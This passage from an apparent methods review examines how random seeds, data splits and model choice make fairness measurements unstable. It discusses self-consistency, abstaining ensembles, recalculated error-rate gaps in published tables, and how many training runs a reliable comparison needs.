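The lowest possible score is about 0.5 rather than 0, because even two coin tosses match half the time. It can fall slightly below 0.5 because the formula never compares a model with itself. A score of 0.68 means that a fifth of the models would have given the opposite answer from the rest.

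Average self-consistency over a test set is 1 minus the average churn. For logistic regression on COMPAS, it was 0.883, so two models disagreed on 11.7% of defendants on average.

The formula doesn't use the true outcome. All 101 models can agree about someone and be wrong, so a high score is no evidence of accuracy.

### How much depends on the kind of model

With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models differed from the majority prediction. For nearly a quarter of the test cases, the models split almost evenly. Self-consistency was almost the same for white and non-white defendants.

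On Adult, which Cooper and colleagues call Old Adult to distinguish it from its replacement, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women. The researchers measured this difference by comparing the shares of men and women at or below each possible score. On average, the shares differed by 12.7 percentage points. The average difference by race in COMPAS was 0.7 points.

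Disagreement varied greatly with the kind of model. In the table, the percentages in each pair are for non-white and white people, in that order, in COMPAS and the New York mortgage data, and for women and men in Adult.

| Data | Measure | Logistic regression | Decision trees | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Self-consistency below 0.75 | 23% / 22% | 62% / 64% | 54% / 54% |
| COMPAS | Average error | 33% / 33% | 39% / 38% | 37% / 36% |
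| Adult | Self-consistency below 0.75 | 2% / 4% | 18% / 38% | 11% / 28% |
| Adult | Average error | 8% / 19% | 11% / 23% | 9% / 21% |
| New York mortgages | Self-consistency below 0.75 | 2% / 2% | 47% / 41% | 36% / 29% |
| New York mortgages | Average error | 20% / 17% | 23% / 20% | 21% / 17% |

Logistic regression was far more consistent than random forests on all three datasets, and slightly more accurate. On COMPAS, the forests' accuracy on their training data was in the mid-90s, compared with the low 70s for logistic regression, but they did worse on new people. This suggests the forests had largely memorised details of their training samples. So the coin-toss predictions are partly a result of using random forests, and a developer could avoid many of them by choosing a different model.

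Cooper and colleagues suspected that variance was high because most fairness datasets are small, so they prepared a much larger collection of more than 140 million US mortgage records from 2007 to 2017 and released software that makes it easier to use. The New York data for 2017 contain 244,107 records, about 40 times as many as COMPAS. Random forests still had a self-consistency below 0.75 for about a third of applicants, so a large dataset doesn't guarantee consistent predictions.

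### An ensemble that can abstain

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. The standard method for resampled data, called bagging, takes a majority vote. If 101 models split 51 to 50, bagging returns the answer with 51 votes, even though adding two more models could reverse it. Cooper and colleagues modified bagging so that the ensemble can decline to answer:

1. Draw 101 resamples of the training data and train a model on each.
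2. Collect the 101 predictions for a new person.
3. Calculate the self-consistency of those predictions.
4. If it is at least 0.75, return the majority prediction. Otherwise abstain, and leave the decision to a person or some other process.

With this threshold, at least 87 of the 101 models must agree. Cooper and colleagues call the method simple ensembling. They emphasise that the right threshold depends on the task, because a higher one means fewer arbitrary predictions but more abstentions.

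They also tried super ensembling to reduce abstentions, in which each of the 101 voters is a bagged ensemble. On COMPAS and Adult, each voter combined 51 models. The abstention rate for random forests on COMPAS fell from about 54% to 11%.

The extra round of voting makes the final answer more repeatable without making the underlying models agree more. Suppose 60% of the possible models would approve an applicant. Self-consistency is about 0.52, so a simple ensemble would abstain. If 51 models vote independently, the majority approves about 93% of the time. Self-consistency among such majority votes is about 0.87, so the super ensemble approves the applicant, even though 40% of the individual models would refuse.

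Both ensembles made fewer errors on the people they made predictions for. On Adult, random forests were wrong about 17% of the time on average, compared with 8% for the simple ensemble and 14% for the super ensemble. The error rate was close to 40% for the people on whom the simple ensemble abstained.

### Fairness gaps before and after ensembling

Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the benchmarks are close to fair after accounting for arbitrariness. The table shows the differences between groups, in percentage points, for their random forests on three datasets. The ensemble figures cover only the people who received a prediction.

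| Data and groups | Measure | Average of single models | Simple ensemble | Super ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women and men | Errors | 12.2 | 6.5 | 10.7 |
| | False negatives | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| | Positive predictions | 20.0 | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| COMPAS, non-white and white | Errors | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| | False negatives | 0.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| | Positive predictions | 13.0 | 24.3 | 18.6 |
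| New York mortgages, Hispanic and non-Hispanic | Errors | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| | False negatives | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| | Positive predictions | 6.3 | 5.1 | 9.4 |

(In the body of the paper, the single-model gap in false negatives for the mortgage data is 0.7 points, but that figure matches the false positives in the detailed results.)

The gap in errors on COMPAS was already small before ensembling, partly because opposite gaps cancel out when rates are averaged. Ensembling made some gaps larger. In the mortgage data, the super ensemble reduced false negatives for both groups but widened the gap between them. The rate fell from 9.0% to 8.0% for Hispanic applicants and from 8.6% to 5.8% for others.

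Adult is a clear exception to the general conclusion, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. They also name the Folktables employment task, where error rates for women and men differed by about 5 points. Their detailed results include other gaps above 3 points. With logistic regression, for example, error rates on the Texas mortgage data differed by 3.4 points between Hispanic and other applicants.

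The shares of positive predictions were never close to equal between groups on COMPAS or Adult. On COMPAS, simple ensembling nearly doubled the gap, from 13.0 to 24.3 points. A majority vote can widen the gap because it gives each person the prediction most models make, however small the majority. Suppose that for each person in group A, 60% of models predict reoffending, and for each person in group B, 40% do. The average shares of positive predictions differ by 20 points. But a majority vote gives everyone in group A a positive prediction and everyone in group B a negative one, a gap of 100 points. Abstentions also affect the comparison by changing which people it includes.

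### What the published rates measure

The conclusion about COMPAS has a more serious problem. Cooper and colleagues define the false positive and false negative rates in the usual way, as shares of the people with a given true outcome. But the rates in their tables add up to each group's overall error rate. For random forests and non-white defendants, the two rates are 18.0% and 19.0%, which add up to 37.0%, and the paper gives an overall error of 36.9%. The usual rates wouldn't add up like this because they have different denominators, so the published figures must be shares of everyone in the group.

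We can recover the usual rates from the same tables, starting with the share of each group that reoffended. The models gave 48.0% of non-white defendants a positive prediction. Subtracting the 18.0% who were false positives and adding the 19.0% who were false negatives gives 49.0% who reoffended. The false negative rate is then 19.0 / 49.0, or 39%. For white defendants, the same calculation gives 19.9 / 38.9, or 51%. The gap between the groups is 12 points instead of 0.9.

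| Data | Gap in | Average of single models | Simple ensemble | Super ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | False negative rate | 10 | 17 | 10 |
| | False positive rate | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| COMPAS | False negative rate | 12 | 27 | 17 |
| | False positive rate | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| New York mortgages | False negative rate | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| | False positive rate | 7 | 18 | 12 |

Rounding in the published figures could shift these recalculated gaps by a point or two, which is too little to explain differences of this size. On COMPAS, among defendants who did not reoffend, the models wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of non-white defendants and 26% of white defendants. Cooper and colleagues say that COMPAS is close to parity under equal opportunity and equalized odds, but both definitions use the conditional rates. The average gaps in those rates are large, and variance between models can't explain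 them because they remain after averaging over about a thousand models.

For Adult, the recalculation reverses the false negative gap. False negatives make up a larger share of all men than of all women because about 32% of the men earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of the women. Among people who earn that much, the models missed 46.5% of the women and 36.6% of the men.

The small gaps in overall error are unaffected. COMPAS is close to fair on average if fairness means that a model is wrong equally often about each group. But a model can have the same overall error for both groups and still tend to make harmful mistakes about one and lenient mistakes about the other.

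### Where the hard cases go

When an ensemble abstains, someone still has to decide. Let $a$ be the share of a group on which the ensemble abstains, $e$ its error rate on the rest of the group, and $h$ the error rate of whoever decides the remaining cases. The group's total error rate is

$$(1-a)\,e + a\,h$$

On Adult, the simple ensemble of random forests abstained on 11.2% of women and 28.4% of men. If the people who take over these cases are wrong 40% of the time, about as often as the models were, the total error rates are 8.2% for women and 19.0% for men, a gap of 10.8 points. On that assumption, about three quarters of the apparent reduction in the gap, from 12.2 points to 6.5, came from leaving out the difficult cases.

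Human reviewers might do better, especially if they can gather more information. Cooper and colleagues argue that abstaining more often for one group may be preferable to giving that group more arbitrary and inaccurate predictions. They also found that abstention rates rarely differed much between groups. But the fairness of the whole process depends on the reviewers, and the study didn't test any. On COMPAS, a court using the simple ensemble of random forests would have to decide more than half its cases without a prediction.

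### A fair average and a fair model

Cooper and colleagues trained 1,010 random forests on COMPAS. The average gap in error between white and non-white defendants was 1.0 point, but one forest had an error rate 9.0 points higher for non-white defendants, and another had one 7.0 points higher for white defendants. A court that used either of these forests would not be treating the groups equally, regardless of how the others performed.

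Some of this range reflects which defendants happened to be in the test set. The three forests with the largest error gaps against white defendants all came from the same train/test split. The three with the largest gaps in false positives against non-white defendants all came from another split. With ten splits, such clusters would be unlikely if only the training sample mattered.

An ensemble has the advantage of being a single model that someone could use, so its gap reflects the decisions people would receive.

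A small gap between groups, whether on average or in one model, does not guarantee that individuals are treated consistently. On COMPAS, predictions were about equally arbitrary for both racial groups, so comparing the groups would reveal little wrong, even though the predictions for many defendants depended on which records happened to be in the training sample.

### Ensembles of neural networks

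Other researchers have used ensembles to deal with the randomness of deep learning. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained neural networks that differed either in their initial weights or in the removal of one training record. Their ensemble returns the most common prediction only if a statistical test shows that its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten models and a 5% significance level, a vote of 9 to 1 passes ($p = 0.02$) and a vote of 8 to 2 fails ($p = 0.11$).

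Black and colleagues prove that, for any person, the chance that an ensemble returns a different answer from the one most possible models would give is no higher than the significance level. They also prove a limit on how often two separately trained ensembles differ, counting an abstention by either one as a difference. If the significance level is 5% and the ensembles abstain on 3% of people, they can differ on at most 16% of people. The experimental results were much better than this limit guarantees. On seven datasets, ensembles of ten models never gave the same person opposite predictions, and in most cases they abstained on only 1% to 5% of people.

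This test checks whether we can be confident which answer has the majority, while self-consistency measures how large the majority is. With 101 models, a vote of 61 to 40 would pass the test at the 5% level, although its self-consistency is only 0.52. Cooper and colleagues require at least 87 votes. With more models, even smaller majorities pass the test, because a slight lead becomes easier to tell from a tie.

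Cooper and colleagues object that a majority can be reliable and still be arbitrary. They think an ensemble shouldn't confidently approve an applicant whom 40% of equally good models would refuse. But the applicant would get the same answer if the lender retrained the ensemble, which is an improvement on a single model. The same objection applies to Cooper and colleagues' own super ensembles, which can also turn a 60% majority into a confident prediction.

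Black and colleagues found that models that make the same decision can differ in their feature attributions, which are scores meant to show how much each input influenced a prediction. On a German credit-risk dataset, two models of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. A lender might therefore keep refusing the same applicant but give a different explanation after each retraining.

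Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, combined the predictions of neural networks that had the same design and training data and differed only in their initial weights, data order and augmentation. They did not let the ensemble abstain. Combining 20 copies of a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, raised accuracy from 51.3% to 58.4% on the ten worst classes and from 90.8% to 92.2% on the ten best. Overall accuracy stopped improving much after four or five models, but accuracy on the worst classes kept rising as more were added.

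Ko and colleagues explain this by churn. Combining models can't change a prediction on which they all agree, and the models disagreed more about the worst classes. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Ko and colleagues chose the best and worst classes by the accuracy of a single model. Some classes would have been among the worst partly because that model happened to do badly on them, and another single model would have done better.

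Their CelebA experiment avoids this problem because they chose the groups in advance. The task was to tell blond people from dark-haired people, and blond men were very rare in the training data. Ensembling raised overall accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%, and accuracy for what appears to be the blond men from 9.4% to 21.8%. That is a large relative gain, but the ensemble still misclassified almost four in five of them. The single-model figure of 9.4% may be imprecise, because Zhuang and colleagues found that error rates for such men varied a lot between runs.

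Whether ensembling reduces a fairness gap depends on which group benefits more. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, the group with the lower accuracy benefited more. In the New York mortgage data, super ensembling reduced false negatives more for non-Hispanic applicants, who already had slightly fewer of them.

### When arbitrary decisions are wrong

Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrary decisions, such as denying someone a loan because of a random choice, are morally troubling only in special circumstances. They are mainly concerned with cases where the same algorithm, or several algorithms based on the same data, arbitrarily excludes a person from many opportunities. They also point out that a system can satisfy the usual measures of group fairness while repeatedly misjudging the same individuals.

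Suppose 1,000 applicants each apply to ten lenders, and half of all possible models would approve any given applicant. If every lender trains its own model independently, an applicant's chance of ten refusals is $(1/2)^{10}$, so only about one of the 1,000 is refused everywhere. If all ten lenders buy the same model, about 500 are refused everywhere. The total number of refusals is the same on average, but in the second case whether someone can borrow at all depends on a few arbitrary details of one training run.

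This argument is less reassuring when people can't try elsewhere. A defendant appears before one court, and someone claiming a public benefit usually deals with one agency. A single arbitrary decision can do lasting damage even if no other institution uses the same model. Public bodies also must meet due process requirements, and Cooper and colleagues regard arbitrariness as a form of unfairness in itself.

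A lottery can be a fair way to choose between people with equally good claims, but that is only a partial defense of arbitrary decisions by models. On the Adult cases where the ensemble abstained, the models were wrong about 40% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. However, low self-consistency shows only that these particular models disagree about someone, and another kind of model or more information might settle the case. People in a lottery also usually know that it is one, whereas a rejected applicant may believe they were rejected for a flaw in the application.

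The two concerns can require opposite remedies. Ensembling makes a prediction depend less on chance, so ten lenders that train large ensembles on similar data will tend to agree about each applicant. That reduces arbitrariness as Cooper and colleagues define it. But if the ensembles all wrongly reject someone, every lender will refuse that person, the outcome that most concerns Creel and Hellman. Abstention helps only where the models disagree, so it can't catch a mistake they all make.

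## Comparing mitigation methods across repeated runs

Testing whether a mitigation method usually works takes repeated runs of both the method and a baseline. Qian and colleagues' fixed-seed experiments showed that comparing one run of each can suggest the opposite of the method's usual effect. Since 2018, other researchers have repeated such comparisons across data splits and seeds, with mixed results.

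### Early comparisons

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared four mitigation methods with ordinary classifiers on five datasets. The largest was Adult, and the smallest covered 118 firefighters seeking promotion. The researchers split each dataset at random ten times, with two thirds for training and one third for testing, and gave every method the same ten splits. No method was both the fairest and the most accurate on every dataset, and a single method's scores could vary greatly between splits.

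On the Adult dataset, one method seemed to offer the best compromise between accuracy and equal treatment of men and women. But its disparate impact had a large standard deviation over the ten splits, which Friedler and colleagues thought might make it less desirable. They advised researchers to report results from a moderate number of random splits instead of one.

A new split changes both the training data and the test set, so the experiment can't show how much of the variation came from differences between models. The firefighters' test set had only about 39 people, so one changed prediction would move a group's selection rate by more than 2.5 percentage points.

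*FairPrep* (2019) reports failing to reproduce these results directly, but finding similar variability in experiments with default settings. It mainly criticizes Friedler and colleagues for tuning the mitigation methods but not the baselines. An untuned baseline may fit the data badly, which can make a tuned method look better than it is, no matter how many splits a researcher uses.

*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. It ran each method on ten random splits of Adult, again using about two thirds of the data for training, and found that accuracy and fairness generally varied little. The two conclusions may conflict less than they seem to, because whether a spread is small depends on the comparison. A standard deviation of 2 points matters little if a method lowers the gap by 20 points, but it can hide the difference between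 two methods that lower it by 18 and 20.

Group size also matters. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* examined one small subgroup of COMPAS across 20 random splits. A fixed limit on the demographic parity gap would have flagged unfairness in about half of the splits, while a test that takes the subgroup's size into account gave the same result in all 20.

Researchers also began to retrain language models with different seeds. Ganesh and colleagues report that Amir and colleagues re-examined mitigation methods for clinical text in 2021 and found no statistically significant improvement once they accounted for randomness in training. That is a reason to doubt the earlier claims, but it doesn't show that the methods have no effect, because a test with few runs or few patients in a group can easily miss a real improvement.

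Sellam and colleagues released 25 versions of the language model BERT in 2021, each pre-trained with a different seed. Fairness and the effect of common mitigation methods both varied significantly between the versions, which led the researchers to question the methods' value. Most researchers download a single pre-trained model and vary only the seed of the final training stage, so they can't measure the variation that comes from pre-training.

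Some evidence suggests that pre-training can be the larger source of variation. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested language models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Repeating the final stage of training with three seeds changed the scores only slightly. Models that shared their pre-training resembled each other more than models that shared their later training data. Most of these biases are errors of reasoning rather than gaps between demographic groups, so the result may not carry over to fairness.

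According to Ginjala and colleagues, Baldini and colleagues found in 2022 that changing only the seed could take a toxic-text classifier from the best trade-off between fairness and performance to the worst. Ganesh and colleagues say that what appears to be the same study found no clear relationship between a language model's size and its fairness, contrary to earlier claims.

In Ganesh and colleagues' own networks, the average odds gap also varied widely between runs despite mitigation, whether they used reweighing, added a loss term for unequal error rates, or used FairBatch, which adjusts the mix of groups in each batch.

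### More recent comparisons

Published scores are often hard to compare even when each comes from many runs. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of mitigation methods, points out that papers prepare and split the same data differently, which makes their reported accuracies on Adult and German Credit differ. Larger studies therefore rerun every method under the same conditions.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight mitigation methods on 32 tasks, using five datasets and four kinds of model. They ran each method 20 times per task, with a new random split of the data each time, and used the Mann-Whitney test to compare the results with and without mitigation. The table shows how many of the 256 combinations of method and task led to a significant change. A positive prediction is the favourable outcome, such as a good credit rating.

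| Rate | Rose | No significant change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, disadvantaged group | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| True positive rate, disadvantaged group | 142 | 103 | 11 |
| Positive predictions, advantaged group | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| True positive rate, advantaged group | 19 | 107 | 130 |

The methods usually worked by raising rates for the disadvantaged group and lowering them for the advantaged one. But each rate did not change significantly in roughly a third or more of the combinations. The methods also differed a lot. MirrorFair raised the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions on 28 of the 32 tasks, while FairMask did so on 15.

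If mitigation had no effect, 256 tests at the 5% level would still give about 13 significant results, split roughly evenly between rises and falls. Some of the eight falls may therefore be due to chance, but 164 rises are too many for chance to explain.

Chen and colleagues also report how often the changes were "large". Roughly, a change counts as large if, when every run with mitigation is compared with every run without it, at least 71% of the comparisons differ in the same direction. Even a small change can meet this standard if results vary little between runs. MirrorFair produced a "large" fall in the advantaged group's rate of positive predictions on 47% of tasks, although its average effect on that rate was only 1.5 percentage points.

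The 20 splits of a dataset overlap, so they are not independent experiments. If each training set is a random 70% of the records, any two training sets share about 70% of their records. An ordinary significance test ignores this overlap and can make the evidence look stronger than it is. With enough splits of the same 1,000 people, almost any difference becomes significant, even though the result still depends on those people.

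Small datasets also need more splits than researchers usually make. Cooper found that error rates and self-consistency on German Credit, which has 1,000 records, became stable only after an "enormous number" of runs. The final analysis used 1,000 splits with 1,001 random forests each, or about a million forests. Friedler and colleagues used 10 splits on the same dataset, and Chen and colleagues used 20.

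Ginjala and colleagues cite a 2026 speech recognition study by Batra and colleagues, who trained a system for Garhwali, a language of northern India, with five seeds. Several reported improvements disappeared on replication. The study measured overall word error rates, so it doesn't show whether differences between groups of speakers were any more reliable.

### A method that barely changed over 20 seeds

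McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) provide a contrary case in *Fairness Theatre*. They studied a system that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programmes, so that advisers can offer help to the others. They built their own model from 168,550 student records and tested six methods that adjust a finished model's predictions, because colleges often buy such systems and can't retrain them.

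One of these, Bias Mitigation, finds predictions that would change if a student belonged to a different group, and replaces some of them. McConvey and colleagues ran it with 20 seeds. When it compared domestic and international students, it changed 706 predictions every time. When it compared age groups, it changed 86 predictions in 19 runs and 87 in the other. The only measurable variation was among 778 students of unknown age, whose false positive rate varied by half a percentage point, or about one student.

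The seed had so little effect because it controlled only one minor step, the fitting of a logistic regression, which gives nearly the same result from any seed. The method chose which group to help by counting students, which involves no randomness. The original prediction model and the data split stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the college's supplier retrained the model.

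The adjustment was also consistently unhelpful. The method treated the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged, although the model already predicted that they would succeed more often. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the gap grew. McConvey and colleagues then changed the method to help whichever group had the lower rate of predicted success. They made the same change to Reject Option, a method that reverses predictions close to the cut-off.

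| Method | Group it tries to help | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | None | 75.6% | 91.6% | 16.0 |
| Bias Mitigation | Smaller group | 75.6% | 95.6% | 20.0 |
| Bias Mitigation | Lower predicted success | 75.6% | 91.6% | 16.0 |
| Reject Option | Smaller group | 71.2% | 92.2% | 21.0 |
| Reject Option | Lower predicted success | 79.4% | 88.1% | 8.7 |

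Repeating runs can't reveal a mistake that every run shares. Changing the rule for choosing a group changed the gap by 4 points for Bias Mitigation and by more than 12 points for Reject Option, while using 20 seeds made no difference to the Bias Mitigation result.

A result can also be stable across seeds but imprecise. The test set contained 42 students whose gender the college had not recorded as male or female. Their true positive rate was 66.7% with every seed, apparently because the model identified 12 of the 18 who succeeded. The 95% interval from resampling the test data ran from 44% to 88%.

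Adjusting a finished model's predictions doesn't always give such repeatable results. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool that sets separate cut-offs for each group. Narla fixed the seeds of all the underlying classifiers, but identical runs still gave different results because the tool has its own source of randomness. It can choose at random between two cut-offs for each person to meet the fairness constraint exactly, and Narla had not set the seed for this step.

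Setting that seed made the runs identical, but only by fixing the outcome of each random choice. A person whose score lies between the two cut-offs could still get a different answer under another seed.

Narla reports results for a single seed, 42. The tool reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of 14 cases where it started above 20 points, and increased it in 3 of 4 cases where it started below 5. With only four cases, chance could easily have contributed to the second result. When a gap is already close to 0, almost any disturbance will increase its absolute size.

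A pipeline is most likely to be stable if it reaches the same solution however its random steps turn out, makes no random choices when predicting, and gives few people scores close to a cut-off. Neural networks often reach different solutions from one training run to the next.

### What to vary and what to keep the same

The right design depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to vary | What to keep the same |
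|---|---|---|
| This finished model has a small gap | Test examples | The model |
| The method reduces the gap when retrained on this dataset | All seeds, and any numerical noise | Training and test data |
| The method reduces the gap for this population | Training data, test data and seeds | The training recipe |
| The method reduces gaps generally | All of these, across many datasets | The rules for tuning and measurement |

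When researchers vary both the data split and the seed, it helps to run every split with every seed. Pairing each of five splits with each of four seeds takes 20 runs, the same number as using 20 splits with a new seed each, but only the first design lets researchers check whether a seed has a similar effect on every split. Ginjala and colleagues combined seeds and compression settings in this way, which let them compare the two.

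**Pairing** makes a comparison more precise. If a method and its baseline use the same split, a test set with unusually difficult examples will tend to affect both. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of each system's gap and $\rho$ the correlation between the two gaps across splits. The difference between them then has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(G_{\text{method}} - G_{\text{baseline}}) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

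If $\sigma$ is 3 points and $\rho$ is 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 if the runs are unrelated. The paired design needs a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

Pairing should help most when a method adjusts the predictions of an existing model, because the method and its baseline share that model. It may help much less when two neural networks share only a seed, because their training soon diverges. Using the same seeds takes no extra effort, but researchers should check that the paired results are correlated before relying on any benefit.

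d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, used a paired design to test a method that searches for fairer settings of a random forest. They repeated each experiment 20 times and gave all the methods the same split each time. They then used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 20 differences by size and checks whether the improvements outweigh the losses. Their method reduced the demographic parity gap significantly in about 85% of comparisons with ordinary classifiers. Against existing mitigation methods, there was no overall winner.

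They also reported an effect size, the probability that a random run of one method scores higher than a random run of the other. This measure ignores the pairing. If a method lowers the gap by exactly 1 point on every split, even though the gap ranges from 5 to 25 points between splits, the Wilcoxon test will be highly significant but the probability will be close to 50%. The average improvement in percentage points is easier to interpret.

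**Test-set uncertainty** should appear beside the spread across runs, because more runs reduce only one of them. Suppose researchers train $R$ models and test them all on the same people. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\nu$ is the error that all the runs share because of who is in the test set, the average gap has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \nu^2}$$

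With $\sigma = 3$ and $\nu = 2$, the standard error is 3.6 points for one run and 2.2 for nine. Reducing it below 2 requires more test data.

Test-set uncertainty alone can make most comparisons inconclusive. Ginjala and colleagues re-examined their earlier benchmark of speech recognisers. On one test collection, the 95% interval for the difference between two systems excluded zero for only 5 of the 36 pairs of systems when they compared accents, and for none when they compared genders. On another collection, with about 11 times as much labelled data, the interval excluded zero for 47% to 78% of pairs. None of these intervals included training variance.

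**Testing many metrics** increases the chance of a false alarm. If a method has no effect on seven independent metrics, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^7$, or 30%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the seven must be significant at the 0.7% level. This correction makes false alarms rare, but it can cause real effects to be missed.

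Ginjala and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that count as significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$th of $m$ with $0.05 \times k/m$. It then accepts every result up to the last one that is within its limit. Suppose seven tests give these p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
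|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.043 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.050 |

Four results would count as significant without a correction, two with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and one with Bonferroni. Ginjala and colleagues tested the effect of audio compression on seven comparisons between groups of speakers. After they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, only the effects for age and gender remained significant, and these went in opposite directions.

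Using fewer metrics is another option. Friedler and colleagues found that many fairness measures rise and fall together, so a method that improves six of them may have made only one or two distinct improvements. They recommend a small set that combines error rates within each group with either disparate impact or the difference in positive predictions. Researchers should also choose their main metric before seeing any results.

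### How many seeds a comparison needs

Small differences between published scores may not hold after retraining. Coakley and Gundersen describe two systems for finding names in text, with published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. When other researchers retrained both with many random seeds, the system with the lower published score did better.

Ginjala and colleagues calculated how large a difference in fairness has to be before it means anything. If one system's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. When two systems are equally fair and equally variable, and their scores follow a normal distribution, the difference between one run of each will be smaller than this limit 95% of the time:

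$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 2.77\,\sigma$$

More runs make smaller differences detectable. With $n$ runs of each system, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of finding a true difference $d$ at the 5% level, $d$ must be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times \sigma^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

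For ethnicity, the ratio of the highest group's word error rate to the lowest group's had a standard deviation of 0.278 across six seeds. If each system is trained only once, their ratios must therefore differ by more than 0.77 to be distinguishable from seed-to-seed variation. Detecting a true difference of 0.5 takes $15.7 \times 0.278^2 / 0.5^2 = 4.9$ seeds per system, which rounds up to five.

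| Groups compared | Measure | $\sigma$ | Limit for two single runs | Seeds needed if $d = 0.5$ | Seeds needed if $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Highest rate / lowest rate | 0.278 | 0.77 | 5 | 2 |
| Accent | Highest rate / lowest rate | 1.219 | 3.38 | 94 | 24 |
| Gender | Highest rate / lowest rate | 0.193 | 0.53 | 3 | 1 |
| Ethnicity | Normalised gap | 0.108 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

The normalised gap looks easy to measure in the last row only because a difference of 0.5 is more than four times $\sigma$ on that scale. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 19 seeds.

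These numbers are much less certain than they look, because each $\sigma$ comes from only six runs. For the ratio between ethnic groups, the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ is about 0.17 to 0.65, so the limit for two single runs could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8. The number of seeds needed depends on $\sigma^2$, so the estimate of five could be anywhere from 2 to 27. Ginjala and colleagues say the figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and interpret the 94 seeds for accent as "more than anyone will train".

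The formula also treats $\sigma$ as known. If researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs, an ordinary t-test with five seeds per system has about a 70% chance of detecting the difference, and reaching 80% takes six seeds. With 960 hours of training data instead of 460, the required number of seeds fell from five to one, so a number calculated for one setting may be badly wrong in another. Using one seed makes sense only if someone has already measured $\sigma$ for a very similar system.

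Models are also harder to compare when their scores don't follow a normal distribution. Coakley and Gundersen cite experiments that ranked older kinds of classifier both by the mean plus or minus two standard deviations and by the 97.5th percentile. The two rankings would usually be similar if the scores were normally distributed, but there was a 94% chance that they disagreed about the top three. If the main worry is an occasional very unfair model, researchers should report the worst runs as well as the average. That takes many more than five seeds, because a failure that happens in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of not appearing in five.

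### Training many times and keeping the fairest model

A developer can also use the variance by training many models and keeping the fairest, as Qian and colleagues suggested. The case for doing this is based on **model multiplicity**, the existence of many models that are equally accurate but differ in other ways. Cooper traces the idea of multiplicity to the statistician Leo Breiman and notes that fairness researchers are currently interested in it.

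If two models are equally accurate and one has a smaller fairness gap, a developer can't justify the other's larger gap as necessary for accuracy. Searching for a model with a smaller gap doesn't require a new loss function or separate cut-offs for each group. The developer uses people's protected attributes to measure the models, but the chosen model needn't use them to make decisions.

Some of the apparent improvement will be luck. On average, the lowest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard deviations below the mean. If all 16 models have a true gap of 10 points and test-set noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the model that looks fairest will appear to have a gap of about 6.5 points.

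If the models do differ, let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of their true gaps and $\nu$ the standard deviation of test-set noise that is independent between models. The fairest of 16 will appear to be $1.77\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2}$ better than average. The share of this improvement that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\nu^2}$$

| True spread $\tau$ (points) | Test-set noise $\nu$ (points) | Apparent improvement | Real improvement |
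|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

One can check whether the models really differ by measuring each model's gap on two random halves of the test data and correlating the results, much as Jordan did for accuracy. A clear positive correlation suggests that the differences are at least partly real. If the correlation is near zero, the search is mostly selecting models that scored well by chance. With 16 models the check is rough, because unrelated measurements can easily give a correlation of 0.4 in either direction.

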